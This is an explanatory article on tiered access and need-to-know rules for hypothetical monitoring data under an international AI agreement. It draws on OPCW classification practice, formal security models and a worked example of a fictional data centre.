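# Tiered access and need-to-know classification for AI monitoring data

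## What AI monitoring data would be, and why access to it needs rules

Tiered access is a way of sharing sensitive records so that different readers see different parts of a collection, or the same part in more or less detail. It is usually combined with a "need to know" rule, under which a person may read a record only if a defined task requires it. Both ideas matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have states prove to each other that they are complying with an international AI agreement. The proof would consist of records about data centres, chips and training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), and some of those records would be valuable targets for theft.

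Monitoring data are the records that an organisation would collect to check whether states are keeping an international agreement on AI, such as power readings, chip registers, declarations and inspection reports. The organisation's permanent staff, called the secretariat, would hold the data. The states party to the agreement, called member states, would supply most of the data and would want to read one another's. This is hypothetical, as no international body holds AI monitoring data today.

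Governments took small steps toward international oversight of AI in the last months of 2026, but none of these steps creates an inspectorate or a store of records. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent oversight in place. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines (The Next Web, "AI firms sign Macron's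 Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth", 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed, but in September the two had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

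### What an agreement could monitor

The records an AI agreement produces depend on what the parties promise. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements into five families: states might transfer knowledge about AI, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources for a common goal, prepare together for emergencies, or regulate how AI is developed and deployed. Pooling requires few new records, since shared institutions tend to report their spending to members anyway. Regulation requires many more. A state would have to show which computations ran in its data centres and also that certain others did not, which is much harder. To support that second claim, it would have to account for nearly all of its finite computing power, so that little remains for hidden activity. A regulatory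 agreement therefore produces records about permitted activity in bulk, most of it ordinary business.

Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a more recent paper by a group of Chinese and Western authors (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), says that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

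The fullest account of what the bookkeeping would involve comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. Organisations with thousands of high-end AI chips would make two kinds of confidential declaration. One covers what they own, perhaps in the form of a chip registry. The other covers what they do with it, and goes much further: it would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, and the data used in training and by customers. Six "layers" of checking would then test whether the declarations are true and complete:

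- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips compute;
- network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips;
- analog sensors, which measure things like power draw and temperature;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- the member states' own intelligence services.

Monitoring files contain very different kinds of information. Power logs describe machines, but interview notes and whistleblower reports describe people, who could lose their jobs or, in some states, face much worse if the files leaked.

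Not everything on the list needs to reach a secretariat. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, declarations of use go into sealed computing equipment that both sides have vetted, and only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail", can leave. If this worked perfectly, the most dangerous records would never be stored in an archive, and nobody would need rules about who may open them. But the technology is not yet that secure. Such schemes often rely on a chip feature called confidential computing. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this feature and related security features. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, that confidential computing would hold against every state-level attacker. Sealed equipment also can't protect records that never go into it, such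 as inspection reports.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal from Uppsala University (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms across 33 international agreements. In that database, inspectors who work for an international institution use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other directly. The paper therefore proposes a Global AI Monitoring Network as the main source of evidence, supported by on-site inspections. The network would gather power-grid data, semiconductor export data, patterns in the use of cloud services, and telemetry (readings that machines send automatically) from operators who volunteer it. Grid companies, customs offices and cloud firms hold much of this data, and an AI developer may never see it. Each of these organizations would have its own reasons to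 keep its records confidential, and an access system would have to respect those reasons.

Two smaller proposals would add other kinds of record. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government, or a designated international body, before they train a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check the notice before granting access. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests an itemised hardware inventory for each data centre, down to memory and cooling systems, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that facilities already submit. Krawec would keep these inventories out of public view and considers the idea hard to carry out for now because it needs a central body to receive them.

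### One data centre, three levels of data

Imagine a private data centre in a country called State A. It draws 100 megawatts and houses 50,000 AI chips.

Raw data are monitoring data as collected or declared, before any analysis. For this site, they are a power reading for every minute and a register of every chip. Ninety days of readings come to 129,600 numbers.

Processed data are what the secretariat derives from the raw data: compute estimates, flagged anomalies, compliance reports. The compute estimate for State A's site over those ninety days (7.776 million seconds) looks like this:

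50,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 40% utilisation × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

The register gives the number of chips, the chip's specification gives its top speed, and the power readings show that the machines were busy throughout. Utilisation, the share of top speed that the chips achieve, is less certain because no meter displays it. Suppose State A has declared a single training run of 1.0 × 10^26 operations. If utilisation was 40%, more than a third of the computing at the site is unexplained and could be a hidden run, but if it was 26%, the declared run accounts for all of it. An analyst would have to go back to the power readings, and probably the declared workload, to say which figure is closer. Baker and colleagues list this kind of modelling among the open research problems.

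Published data are data that anyone outside the organisation and its member governments may read. Here, the only published data are one number a year, the total computation for the region where the site is.

A rival state would learn most from the raw data. The power readings would show when long jobs start, how often they break off and how quickly staff restart them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, says a monitor could learn in this way how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities support national-security work. A thief would want the register, which lists chips worth $1.5 billion at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100.

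Researchers disagree about how much the register would help an attacker, whether armed with missiles or malware. Baker and colleagues are not very worried about targeting, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and a state can shield a site or deter an attack on it. They regard ownership records as much less sensitive than records of use, which contain a laboratory's core intellectual property. Harack and colleagues worry more, because a military that comes to see chips as a crucial part of its power will not want a foreign verifier to know where all of them are. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. A rival can probably find a commercial site of 100 megawatts without a declaration, and Harack and colleagues themselves point out that a check does a state no harm if foreign intelligence has already learned whatever it would reveal.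 The contents and daily activity of State A's data centre are therefore more sensitive than its address, though the address of a military site might be sensitive too.

Processed data are less useful to the thief because they lack the minute-by-minute detail. But the rival can still learn from the figure of 1.6 × 10^26 roughly how large a training run the site could have completed in a quarter. If the secretariat produced such an estimate every week, the series would start to show the pace of the laboratory's work. Daley warns that even a sequence of aggregate reports may reveal the cadence of its experiments. Flagged anomalies are in one respect more sensitive than anything in the raw data, because a government that wanted to cheat could learn from them what the secretariat notices and, from the gaps, what it misses. A rule that treated all processed data as less sensitive than raw data would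 therefore leave the anomaly list badly protected.

The regional total reveals very little if the region has twenty large sites. If it has two, the owner of the other site can subtract its own consumption to get State A's figure. If it has only one, the regional total is that site's total. Daley observes that readers can also combine the number with satellite pictures, hiring notices and scientific publications. Since a published figure can't be withdrawn, they can do this again years later with better tools.

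### Two opposite failures

If an access system leaks data, the leak harms the data centre's owner and may do more harm to the agreement, since member states supply most of the records and can supply them late, in vague terms, or not at all. Fear of a leak may be enough to make them do this. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers could obtain the inspectors' findings about his security apparatus and use them against his regime. They also say the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a formal verification protocol partly because inspectors of the biotechnology industry might have had to see trade secrets.

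The other failure is to restrict the data so tightly that parties cannot check one another. If only a few secretariat staff may open State A's readings, and State B is told only that State A complies, State B cannot test the 40% figure. It has to trust the staff or rely on its own spies, and it would have had little need for the agreement if it were content to rely on spies.

Both fears were present in the 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had offered three on-site inspections a year to verify the ban, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismology could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have provided assurance, but they would also have created opportunities for espionage. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests,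 which were the ones that needed intrusive checking. Daley, who presents the episode as a lesson for AI, notes that the number of inspections was not the only point in dispute.

Daley thinks that with AI the two failures make each other worse. A state that fears what others may infer from its records hands over fewer of them. The others become less sure that it is complying, so they, or the sceptics in their legislatures, demand more intrusive access, which revives the original fear. Better analytic software does not solve this, because tools that can find a prohibited training run in the data will also reveal other things. The monitored state has to consider what a rival could extract from stored records with future systems as well as present ones. Given how fast AI has been improving, this worry seems reasonable, and it is a reason to limit how long the secretariat keeps raw data as well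 as who reads them.

Daley asks for "filterability". The monitoring system should let a reader see whether a state complies without seeing its other data, and should let that state verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Sealed hardware could do some of the filtering, and people following rules would have to do the rest. For example, State B might see the power readings for one disputed two-week period but never the chip register. Daley acknowledges that it is conjecture whether any such arrangement would withstand a determined government.

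Three existing organisations have had to avoid both failures, and their practice is the best evidence available. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for signs of nuclear explosions with a network of 337 facilities. Its treaty gives all member states equal access to the data, whereas one draft AI agreement would favour the United States and China. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities and keeps states' declarations confidential. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors to enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it marks its confidential records by the harm their disclosure could do.

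None of the three deals with anything quite like State A's data centre. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model and a cyberweapon. An inspector who finds sarin has therefore found a violation, whereas the activity recorded in State A's power log is usually ordinary business.

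## Classification marks and how they grade records

A leak of State A's power log would do far more harm than a leak of the yearly regional total. A classification mark is a label on a record that shows how much harm disclosure could do, and so how carefully anyone who holds the record must protect it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the most fully worked model, set out in its Policy on Confidentiality (OPCW, 2017). Member states adopted the policy in 1997 and revised it in November 2017. It suits AI better than its subject suggests. Feakes (1998), in *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation*, a report on a workshop of officials and researchers, notes that the policy's main purpose was to protect the chemical industry's business information. It was not meant to keep weapons programmes secret.

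### Three marks and two tests

The OPCW's marks are Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. Each carries the prefix "OPCW", so that nobody confuses it with a national marking.

- Restricted is for information whose disclosure "would be prejudicial" to the convention's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a state, a company, a public body or a citizen. Examples are routine confidential letters and general reports on the results of verification.
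- Protected is for information whose disclosure "may cause substantial damage" to the same interests. Examples are unpublished details of production processes, inspection reports, notes on anomalies at a plant, and the secretariat's plans for future inspections.
- Highly Protected is for information whose disclosure "would cause serious damage", including damage to national security or commercial secrecy. Examples are samples and their laboratory results, site plans, the settings of a production process, and lists of customers with the quantities sold to them.

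These criteria are open to interpretation. The policy does not define the line between "substantial" and "serious" damage, and the middle mark requires only that damage *may* follow, while the marks above and below it require that damage *would* follow. States' declarations appear among the examples for all three marks because, under the policy, each state decides how sensitive its declaration is.

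Besides damage, officials must weigh the "particular or selective advantage" that disclosure could give to a person, a company or a state. This test covers records that would harm nobody if made public but would help a single reader who had them alone. For example, a rival laboratory could use a log of how often State A's long training jobs crash to avoid a bad cluster design, and it would benefit most if no other rival had seen the log. AI developers compete on small gains in efficiency, so almost any operational detail would give somebody such an advantage.

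A mark settles how people must protect a record, and a separate decision, the scope of access, settles who may read it.

The secretariat's unclassified material, which falls below Restricted, has also had a label since 2024. Melono (2024) announced in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* that the secretariat would label all of it "OPCW Official". The label appears even on documents that anyone can download, such as the OPCW's (2025) January update on overdue declarations. This is useful because, if every record carries some label, a record without one is a mistake, and the person who finds it knows to ask. An AI secretariat that took in millions of automatic readings would have good reason to start with such a label.

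### From the first mark to the last

A record enters the system when a state hands it over or an inspector collects it. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention, information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so. It is also confidential if the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the convention.

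The supplying state then chooses the mark. It should consider the criteria, but the examples do not bind it. The OPCW (2008), in a handbook supplement for national officials, acknowledges that a state has "ultimate authority" over the level. If a state supplies unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General marks it provisionally and promptly asks the state to confirm, change or remove the mark.

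Inspections call for more caution because inspectors see things that nobody has graded in advance. If a state reveals something sensitive to an inspector without saying how sensitive it is, the inspector must treat it as Highly Protected until the state says otherwise. Inspectors may not record sensitive information that has nothing to do with compliance, and any that reaches headquarters anyway is Highly Protected by default. Process diagrams and similar papers can stay at the plant, where inspectors read them during the visit, so the secretariat never holds them and doesn't have to mark them. An AI agreement could treat training code and model weights the same way.

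When the secretariat writes its own documents, the author gives each one a provisional mark, and the Director-General or a delegate decides the final mark. A document that draws on states' confidential records must bear at least the highest mark among its sources, and a higher one if the analysis reveals something more sensitive than any of them. If only part of a document is sensitive, the author may mark paragraphs separately or move the sensitive material into an annex. The whole document still carries the highest mark of any part, but staff can share the less sensitive parts separately.

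Lowering a mark is harder than setting one. The state that supplied a record can have the record's mark changed on request. A state that has received the record, or a senior official who uses it, can also ask, but must show a clear operational need, and the supplying state must consent in writing. If the supplying state never answers, the mark stays. The same rules apply when the record is part of a document that the secretariat wrote.

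A state may name an end date for the mark when it supplies a record. If it names none, the mark lasts indefinitely by default under the policy. This is in tension with the annex, which calls for criteria that ensure the "justified durability" of confidentiality. Removing a mark does not make a record public, because release outside the organisation needs separate approval.

### Marking State A's records

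The grades below are illustrative, because no AI body exists to mark State A's records. They come from applying the OPCW's criteria to the data centre with 50,000 chips. The last column shows the result if the secretariat also follows the rule on derived documents strictly.

| Record | Mark on its own content | Reason | Mark under the derived-document rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reading for every minute | Highly Protected | Shows when long jobs start, fail and resume, much as process settings do for a chemical plant | Unchanged (raw data) |
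| Register of all chips | Protected | Helps a thief and shows capacity, though a rival can find a commercial site anyway; a military site would justify Highly Protected | Unchanged (raw data) |
| Declaration of one training run of 1.0 × 10^26 operations | Protected | Unpublished technical information, but only one coarse figure | Unchanged (raw data) |
| Training code and model weights | Highly Protected | The laboratory's core intellectual property; better left on site | Unchanged (raw data) |
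| Whistleblower's report | Highly Protected | Could cost a named person a job or worse, and the criteria count harm to individuals | Unchanged (raw data) |
| Compute estimate for one quarter | Protected | Shows roughly how large a run the site could have completed | Highly Protected, because analysts used the power readings |
| List of flagged anomalies | Highly Protected | Would teach a cheating government what the secretariat notices | Highly Protected |
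| Finding that State A complies | Restricted | A general result of verification | Highly Protected, unless State A consents to less |
| Yearly computing total for a region with twenty sites | No mark | Reveals very little about any one site | Highly Protected, unless the supplying states consent to less |

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, the OPCW lists information about anomalies under Protected, one step below the grade in the table. The higher grade seems right for AI because a list that helps people cheat would damage the agreement itself, and the criteria cover that damage as well as damage to a state.

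The register's grade depends on how worried the person grading it is about military targeting. Someone who worries as little as Baker and colleagues would find Protected sufficient, but a defence ministry that shared the concern of Harack and colleagues would choose Highly Protected. Under the OPCW's rules, the ministry's choice would prevail because its government supplies the record.

The bottom two rows show a more serious problem. The derived-document rule puts the compliance finding and the regional total in the same class as the power log, even though they are the records the secretariat would most want to share.

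### How marks spread upward

The OPCW has good reason to worry about derived documents, because harmless records can become sensitive in combination. Suppose State A supplies two records marked Restricted. A delivery notice shows that 10,000 of a site's 50,000 chips arrived in March. A table of monthly electricity use shows that the site drew 80 megawatts on average until the end of April and 100 megawatts from May. The new chips are a fifth of the total, so they would account for a fifth of the 100 megawatts, which matches the increase of 20. A reader can conclude that State A took about two months to put the new chips to work. Repeating the exercise for every site in the country would show how fast State A can mobilise computing power, which Daley lists among the things that monitoring could reveal.

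The OPCW's policy requires a higher mark when combining sources produces information more sensitive than the sources themselves. But the higher mark protects only the secretariat's own analysis. Any member state that holds the two Restricted records can do the same calculation itself. To protect the result, someone would have to notice the problem before both records went out, and then either raise the mark on one of them or make it less detailed, for example by giving yearly electricity use instead of monthly. The policy requires staff to evaluate incoming documents for confidential content, but it does not describe a check on what a document could reveal when combined with those already in circulation. An AI agreement would need such a check.

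The rule has an unwelcome effect in the other direction. The power log is Highly Protected, so the compute estimate is too, and so is any compliance report that relies on the estimate. Now suppose the secretariat compiles an annual report with a chapter on each of forty member states, and each chapter has, independently, a one-in-ten chance of containing a Highly Protected item. The chance that no chapter contains one is

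0.9^40 ≈ 0.015

or 1.5%. The report will almost certainly be Highly Protected, although on average thirty-six of its forty chapters contain nothing that deserves the mark.

The OPCW's own examples show this difficulty. They list inspection reports under Protected but laboratory results from an inspection under Highly Protected, so a report that relied on those results would have to take the higher mark. Under the policy, the Director-General or the head of the Office of Confidentiality and Security may authorise an exception. This might allow a lower mark for a finding that State A complies, since the finding repeats nothing from the power log. A report that prints State A's peak reading would not qualify, because the reading keeps its mark until State A consents in writing to a lower one.

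Marking by paragraph is probably the better remedy. It would lift the restriction on the thirty-six harmless chapters of the annual report. The OPCW permits it but does not require it, so an author in a hurry will mark the whole document. An AI secretariat could make it compulsory and have software do much of the marking, since power logs and chip registers are tables whose columns can each be marked separately.

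### Over-marking and inconsistent marks

Feakes reports that in its first year the OPCW "erred on the side of caution" to convince states and companies that it could keep their secrets. Participants expected it to relax as it gained experience. One of their complaints was that the organisation could not name two additional states that had declared chemical weapons, which they thought undermined its credibility.

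Part of that complaint still stands. By 2003 the OPCW could name India, but its *Consolidated Unclassified Verification Implementation Report* (2003) referred to another possessor only as "a third State Party". In a footnote to the report on 2017, the OPCW (2018) explained that one state had asked it to treat the state's name as highly protected information. The destruction of all declared stockpiles ended in July 2023, but the same footnote appears in the report on 2024, where the OPCW (2025) names seven of the eight states that have declared chemical weapons and calls the remaining one "a State Party". The state may have a good reason for keeping the mark, but outsiders cannot judge because the policy does not require states to explain their marks. This case shows how long a mark can last if only its owner can remove it, but one name is far too little evidence to show how common over-marking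 is.

Marks also differ from one state to another. Workshop participants heard that one government may regard as highly sensitive what another regards as not sensitive at all. The OPCW's annex calls for criteria "to be applied uniformly" and also requires the classification system to protect the rights of the states that supply information, but it is hard to do both. Suppose States A and B run identical data centres, and A marks its power log Highly Protected while B marks its log Restricted. An analyst who compares the logs must mark the comparison Highly Protected. The most cautious state therefore sets the level for any joint analysis, even for states that were content to be open.

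States also have an incentive to mark records high. Too low a mark may expose a state's secret, while the burden of too high a mark falls mostly on the secretariat and other readers. That burden can be considerable. Under the procedure that the OPCW (2008) described, a diplomat who wanted a confidential document had to make an appointment and collect it in person from a particular room at headquarters, in front of two staff members. States were asked not to send classified papers by e-mail, post, courier or ordinary fax. These precautions are reasonable for a site plan but rather heavy for a routine letter, and the handbook applied them to both. The policy has no penalty for over-marking, and another state that thinks a mark is too high can only ask for a change. The advantage test strengthens this incentive for AI, since an official who wants a reason to mark a record high will nearly always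 find one.

It is unclear how much over-marking happens at the OPCW. The policy requires the Director-General to report each year on the estimated number of confidential items that the secretariat received, generated, stored and disseminated, but it does not require a count for each mark. A member state could learn from such a report that the archive had grown, but not whether a larger share of it was Highly Protected. The nearest published figure counts incidents in which states made errors in handling confidential information. According to the OPCW's report on 2024, these fell from 25 to 10 after staff gave extra training at regional meetings. The drop is encouraging, but a state can correctly handle a document that never needed its mark, so the figure does not measure over-marking.

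An AI agreement could do better by requiring yearly counts by mark and by supplying state, which would reveal almost nothing about any data centre. If one state marked 95% of its records Highly Protected and comparable states marked 30%, the others would at least know whom to question. End dates would help too. A mark would lapse after, say, five years unless its owner renewed it, though a state could ask for a longer period. Future software may extract more from old power logs, so the secretariat could delete raw data when the mark lapses instead of opening it to more readers.

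Fewer marks might also reduce the trouble. Feakes records that in 1998 the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, had one category of confidential information where the OPCW had three. Confidentiality had also become much less of an issue at the IAEA, because states had come to trust the agency with their information. That trust took decades to build, so the number of categories may have had little effect. A single category avoids arguments about levels, but staff must then either protect every letter as strictly as a site plan or leave site plans underprotected. AI monitoring data range from regional totals to model weights, so one category would fit them badly.

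### Marks and concealment

Under the OPCW's policy, a state may not use a confidentiality designation to conceal non-compliance, for example by marking incriminating records Highly Protected. A designation does not weaken the state's duty to demonstrate compliance, and a state cannot use one to withhold information that the convention requires to be shared with the other states. Similarly, an inspected state cannot object to including a fact in the preliminary findings if the inspection team has consulted it fully and still maintains that the fact is relevant to compliance.

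The prohibition alone would not stop a determined cheat, who is already breaking more important rules. It has force because a mark does not prevent the secretariat from reading a record. Suppose State A has hidden a training run and marks its power log Highly Protected. Analysts assigned to check that site can still read the log, find the unexplained computing and report it. They have to handle the log with more care, but they reach the same conclusion as they would have if it were marked Restricted.

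State B is in a weaker position because it can insist on seeing a Highly Protected record only if the agreement lists that kind of record among the data every member state receives. The OPCW's annex has such a list, which includes states' initial and annual declarations whatever their mark. If an AI agreement listed declarations but not power readings, State A could honestly mark its log at the top level and withhold it from State B without breaking any rule. State B would then have to trust the secretariat's compute estimate. Protection against concealment by marking therefore depends on what the list includes, and negotiators would do better to spend their time on that than on the names of the marks.

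### Full and redacted versions in AI law

The AI laws passed so far rely less on graded marks than on two versions of the same document, one full and one redacted for wider reading. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and they do not routinely have to submit the full text to a regulator. They must keep the redacted material for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe in the published version what kind of material they cut and why.

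Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their full safety frameworks and model reports. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out anything that would weaken security or expose commercial secrets. Article 78 of the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, requires authorities that receive confidential material to protect it, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data once they no longer need it.

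The chemical-weapons system has some experience with the same method. In 2002 the United States submitted a redacted version of its annual declaration, and the OPCW noted soon afterwards that four other states had asked for copies. State A could similarly supply its full power log marked Highly Protected and a table of daily averages marked Restricted. The secretariat could then circulate the table without asking for consent each time, because State A would have chosen the lower mark itself.

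California's requirement that companies explain each redaction is worth copying, since the OPCW lets a state choose the highest classification mark without giving reasons. Someone also needs to be able to compare the redacted version with the original. The AI Office can do that for the frameworks it receives, and the secretariat of an AI agreement could do it for State A's daily averages. Under SB 53, only the company that made the redactions routinely holds both versions.

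## The need-to-know rule for staff

Under the OPCW's policy, officials decide separately for each item who may read it, so clearance for the item's mark is not enough. Suppose two analysts at the secretariat both have clearance for Highly Protected records, the top of the three marks, but one works on State A and the other on State B. The second analyst still has no right to open State A's power log, which is Highly Protected.

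The policy grants access to confidential information by need to know, which depends on the task the organisation has given a person. Nobody, including senior managers, may see such information by virtue of rank alone. The Director-General makes the final decision in doubtful cases. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, adopted a similar rule decades earlier. Its *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) allows a staff member who learns a commercial secret to tell only the Director General and those colleagues whom the Director General authorises because of their official duties.

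### From job description to open file

The OPCW's annex requires a formal description of every post before anyone is hired for it, including what confidential information the post needs, if any. Before a new analyst opens a state's records, she also signs a secrecy agreement that covers her employment and the five years after it. The annex separately forbids former staff to disclose what they learned, indefinitely, so the five-year limit matters less than it seems to.

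Only certain senior officials may grant access to a record, and only to people they supervise whose duties are directly related to its subject. For a Protected record, the official must refer to the employee's particular functions. For a Highly Protected record, the official must also put the scope of access in writing, case by case.

The secretariat keeps a register of the employees who regularly handle each state's data, and it must notify a state at least thirty days before it clears anyone new. For inspectors, notice of their proposed designation is enough, and the convention lets the state reject them at that point. For office staff, the state has time to complain but no veto. An AI agreement would have to choose between these two models. A veto would let a state pick its own examiners, but a state with no say at all might send less data.

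Thirty days is also a long time to wait during an investigation. If an odd pattern appears in State A's power log on 1 March, and the secretariat's best power engineer isn't on State A's register, she can't open the log until 31 March. The secretariat could avoid the delay by clearing a few specialists for every state in advance, but that would lengthen each state's list of readers.

The last protection is to replace the facility's name with a code. The OPCW's policy requires a coding system that prevents staff from directly identifying the site behind a file, as far as effective verification allows. A code would protect a data centre poorly, because anyone who knows that State A has only one site drawing 100 megawatts can recognise it from the readings. Staff who are only looking for interrupted jobs don't need to know the number of megawatts, so the secretariat could give them the readings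 as percentages of the site's peak.

### The rule in formal terms

A secretariat could write the whole rule as a test that software runs whenever a reader *r* asks for a record *d* at time *t*. The software opens the record only if all four conditions hold:

1. clearance(*r*) ≥ mark(*d*)
2. compartments(*d*) ⊆ compartments(*r*)
3. *r* has a task at time *t* that requires *d*
4. *r* meets every condition that the originator of *d* has set

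A compartment is a subject group, such as "State A, power". The symbol ⊆ means that every compartment on the record is on the reader's list, so a reader who holds only two of a record's three compartments fails this condition. The originator is the state or office that supplied or wrote the record.

Conditions 1 and 2 are more than fifty years old. In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) defined security for computers that held military and government files. They called the state of a computer a "compromise" if any reader had access to a file without sufficient clearance or without all of the file's need-to-know categories. They then proved that a computer that starts without a compromise will never reach one if it never changes marks, clearances or categories and applies both conditions to every new access. The proof is by induction. The starting state is safe, and each step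 adds only accesses that meet both conditions, so every later state is safe.

The result still holds if a reader's clearance rises or she gains categories, or if a record's mark is lowered or it loses categories, because none of these changes can make a permitted access forbidden. The opposite changes can, because a reader may have a file open when she loses the right to it. Bell and LaPadula left those cases for later work and expected them to raise severe problems. At an AI secretariat, such changes would happen every week, because tasks end, people change jobs, and State A may decide that its chip register needs a higher mark. The software would therefore have to repeat the test after each such change and close any file that no longer passes, although the reader would still know what she had already read.

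The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone can get work done. Bell and LaPadula pointed out that a system would still count as secure if its rules stopped users from ever gaining access to anything.

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, published three years later, took up what happens to information after somebody has read it. It isn't enough to stop a person from opening a file if a colleague with access can copy the contents into a file that the person may open. Denning gave each piece of information a class, which may consist of a level and a set of categories, and worked out the class of anything derived from several sources. In the terms used here, if two records have marks *m*₁ and *m*₂ and sets of compartments *K*₁ and *K*₂, a document that draws on both has the class

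(max(*m*₁, *m*₂), *K*₁ ∪ *K*₂)

that is, the higher mark and all the compartments of both. Such classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class that is at least as high as either of them. State A's chip register is Protected and belongs to "State A, chips". Its power log is Highly Protected and belongs to "State A, power". A compute estimate based on both is Highly Protected and belongs to both compartments. The OPCW's rule on derived documents does the same for marks, and the lattice extends it to compartments.

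Neither model contains the third condition. Bell and LaPadula's categories are standing labels, like project numbers. A label shows that someone works on State A's power data, but not that she needs last February's readings. Software can't judge that need on its own, but a supervisor could open a case for each piece of work, such as "State A, first-quarter estimate", that lists the readers, the records and a closing date. The software could then check requests against the case.

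### Four requests for State A's records

Suppose State A's only condition on its power log and chip register is that no national of State B, its main rival, may read them without State A's consent. Four people at the secretariat make requests.

| Request | Clearance | Compartments | Task | State A's condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst preparing the quarterly compute estimate asks for ninety days of power readings | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Granted |
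| A technician who maintains the servers asks to open the power log to test a backup | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Refused |
| The director of verification asks for the power log before a meeting with State A's ambassador | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Refused |
| An inspector from State B, who is due to count chips at the site, asks for the register | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Refused unless State A consents |

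Meeting the conditions for the power log doesn't give the analyst access to other files. If she asked for the whistleblower's report about the same site, she would fail the second condition, even though the report has the same mark as the log.

The technician has a high clearance because anyone who repairs a server could reach whatever is on it. But he doesn't need to read the log to check that it was copied correctly. He can compare checksums, which are short codes that a computer calculates from each file. If the copy differs from the original, the checksums will almost certainly differ too. Some maintenance brings technicians close to the data, so the OPCW restricts its servers to cleared staff and requires supervision and a record of repairs.

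The director can have the compliance finding but not the log, because the finding is all she needs for the meeting. If two analysts disagreed about whether the chips had run at 40% or 26% of top speed and she had to settle it, reading the log would be part of her job. Because directors grant access, though, she could get around the rule by assigning herself a task that requires the log. The OPCW makes every grant of access subject to review by the Director-General. A second signature on any access a manager grants herself would be an easy requirement to add.

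The inspector's case is the hard one because she passes every test that concerns her work, and the only objection is her nationality. The OPCW's confidentiality rules provide for telling a state who is about to see its data, but not for banning a whole nationality. If an AI agreement allowed such conditions, State A could keep citizens of State B, its closest rival, away from its files, and State B would do the same in return. These two states probably also have the most people who understand large training runs.

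### UNSCOM and national intelligence

State A's worry about that inspector has a precedent. In 1991 the UN Security Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for intelligence and many of its experts.

Ritter (1998), in *Yale-UN Oral History*, recalled that the United States at first showed its satellite pictures only to the Americans on UNSCOM's staff. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who worked for UNSCOM from 1991 to 1998, was among those who told the US government that a UN body could not work that way. The government gave way, and from then on UNSCOM itself decided who needed to see a picture to plan an inspection, often including Russian and French staff.

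The new rule limited staff's access to information but didn't address their loyalty. Ritter also said that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors told their governments about a briefing centre in Bahrain, which the United States ran with three allies, and that those governments told Iraq. This is one man's account of his colleagues, given two months after he resigned in anger at Washington. But reports about the United States damaged UNSCOM the most.

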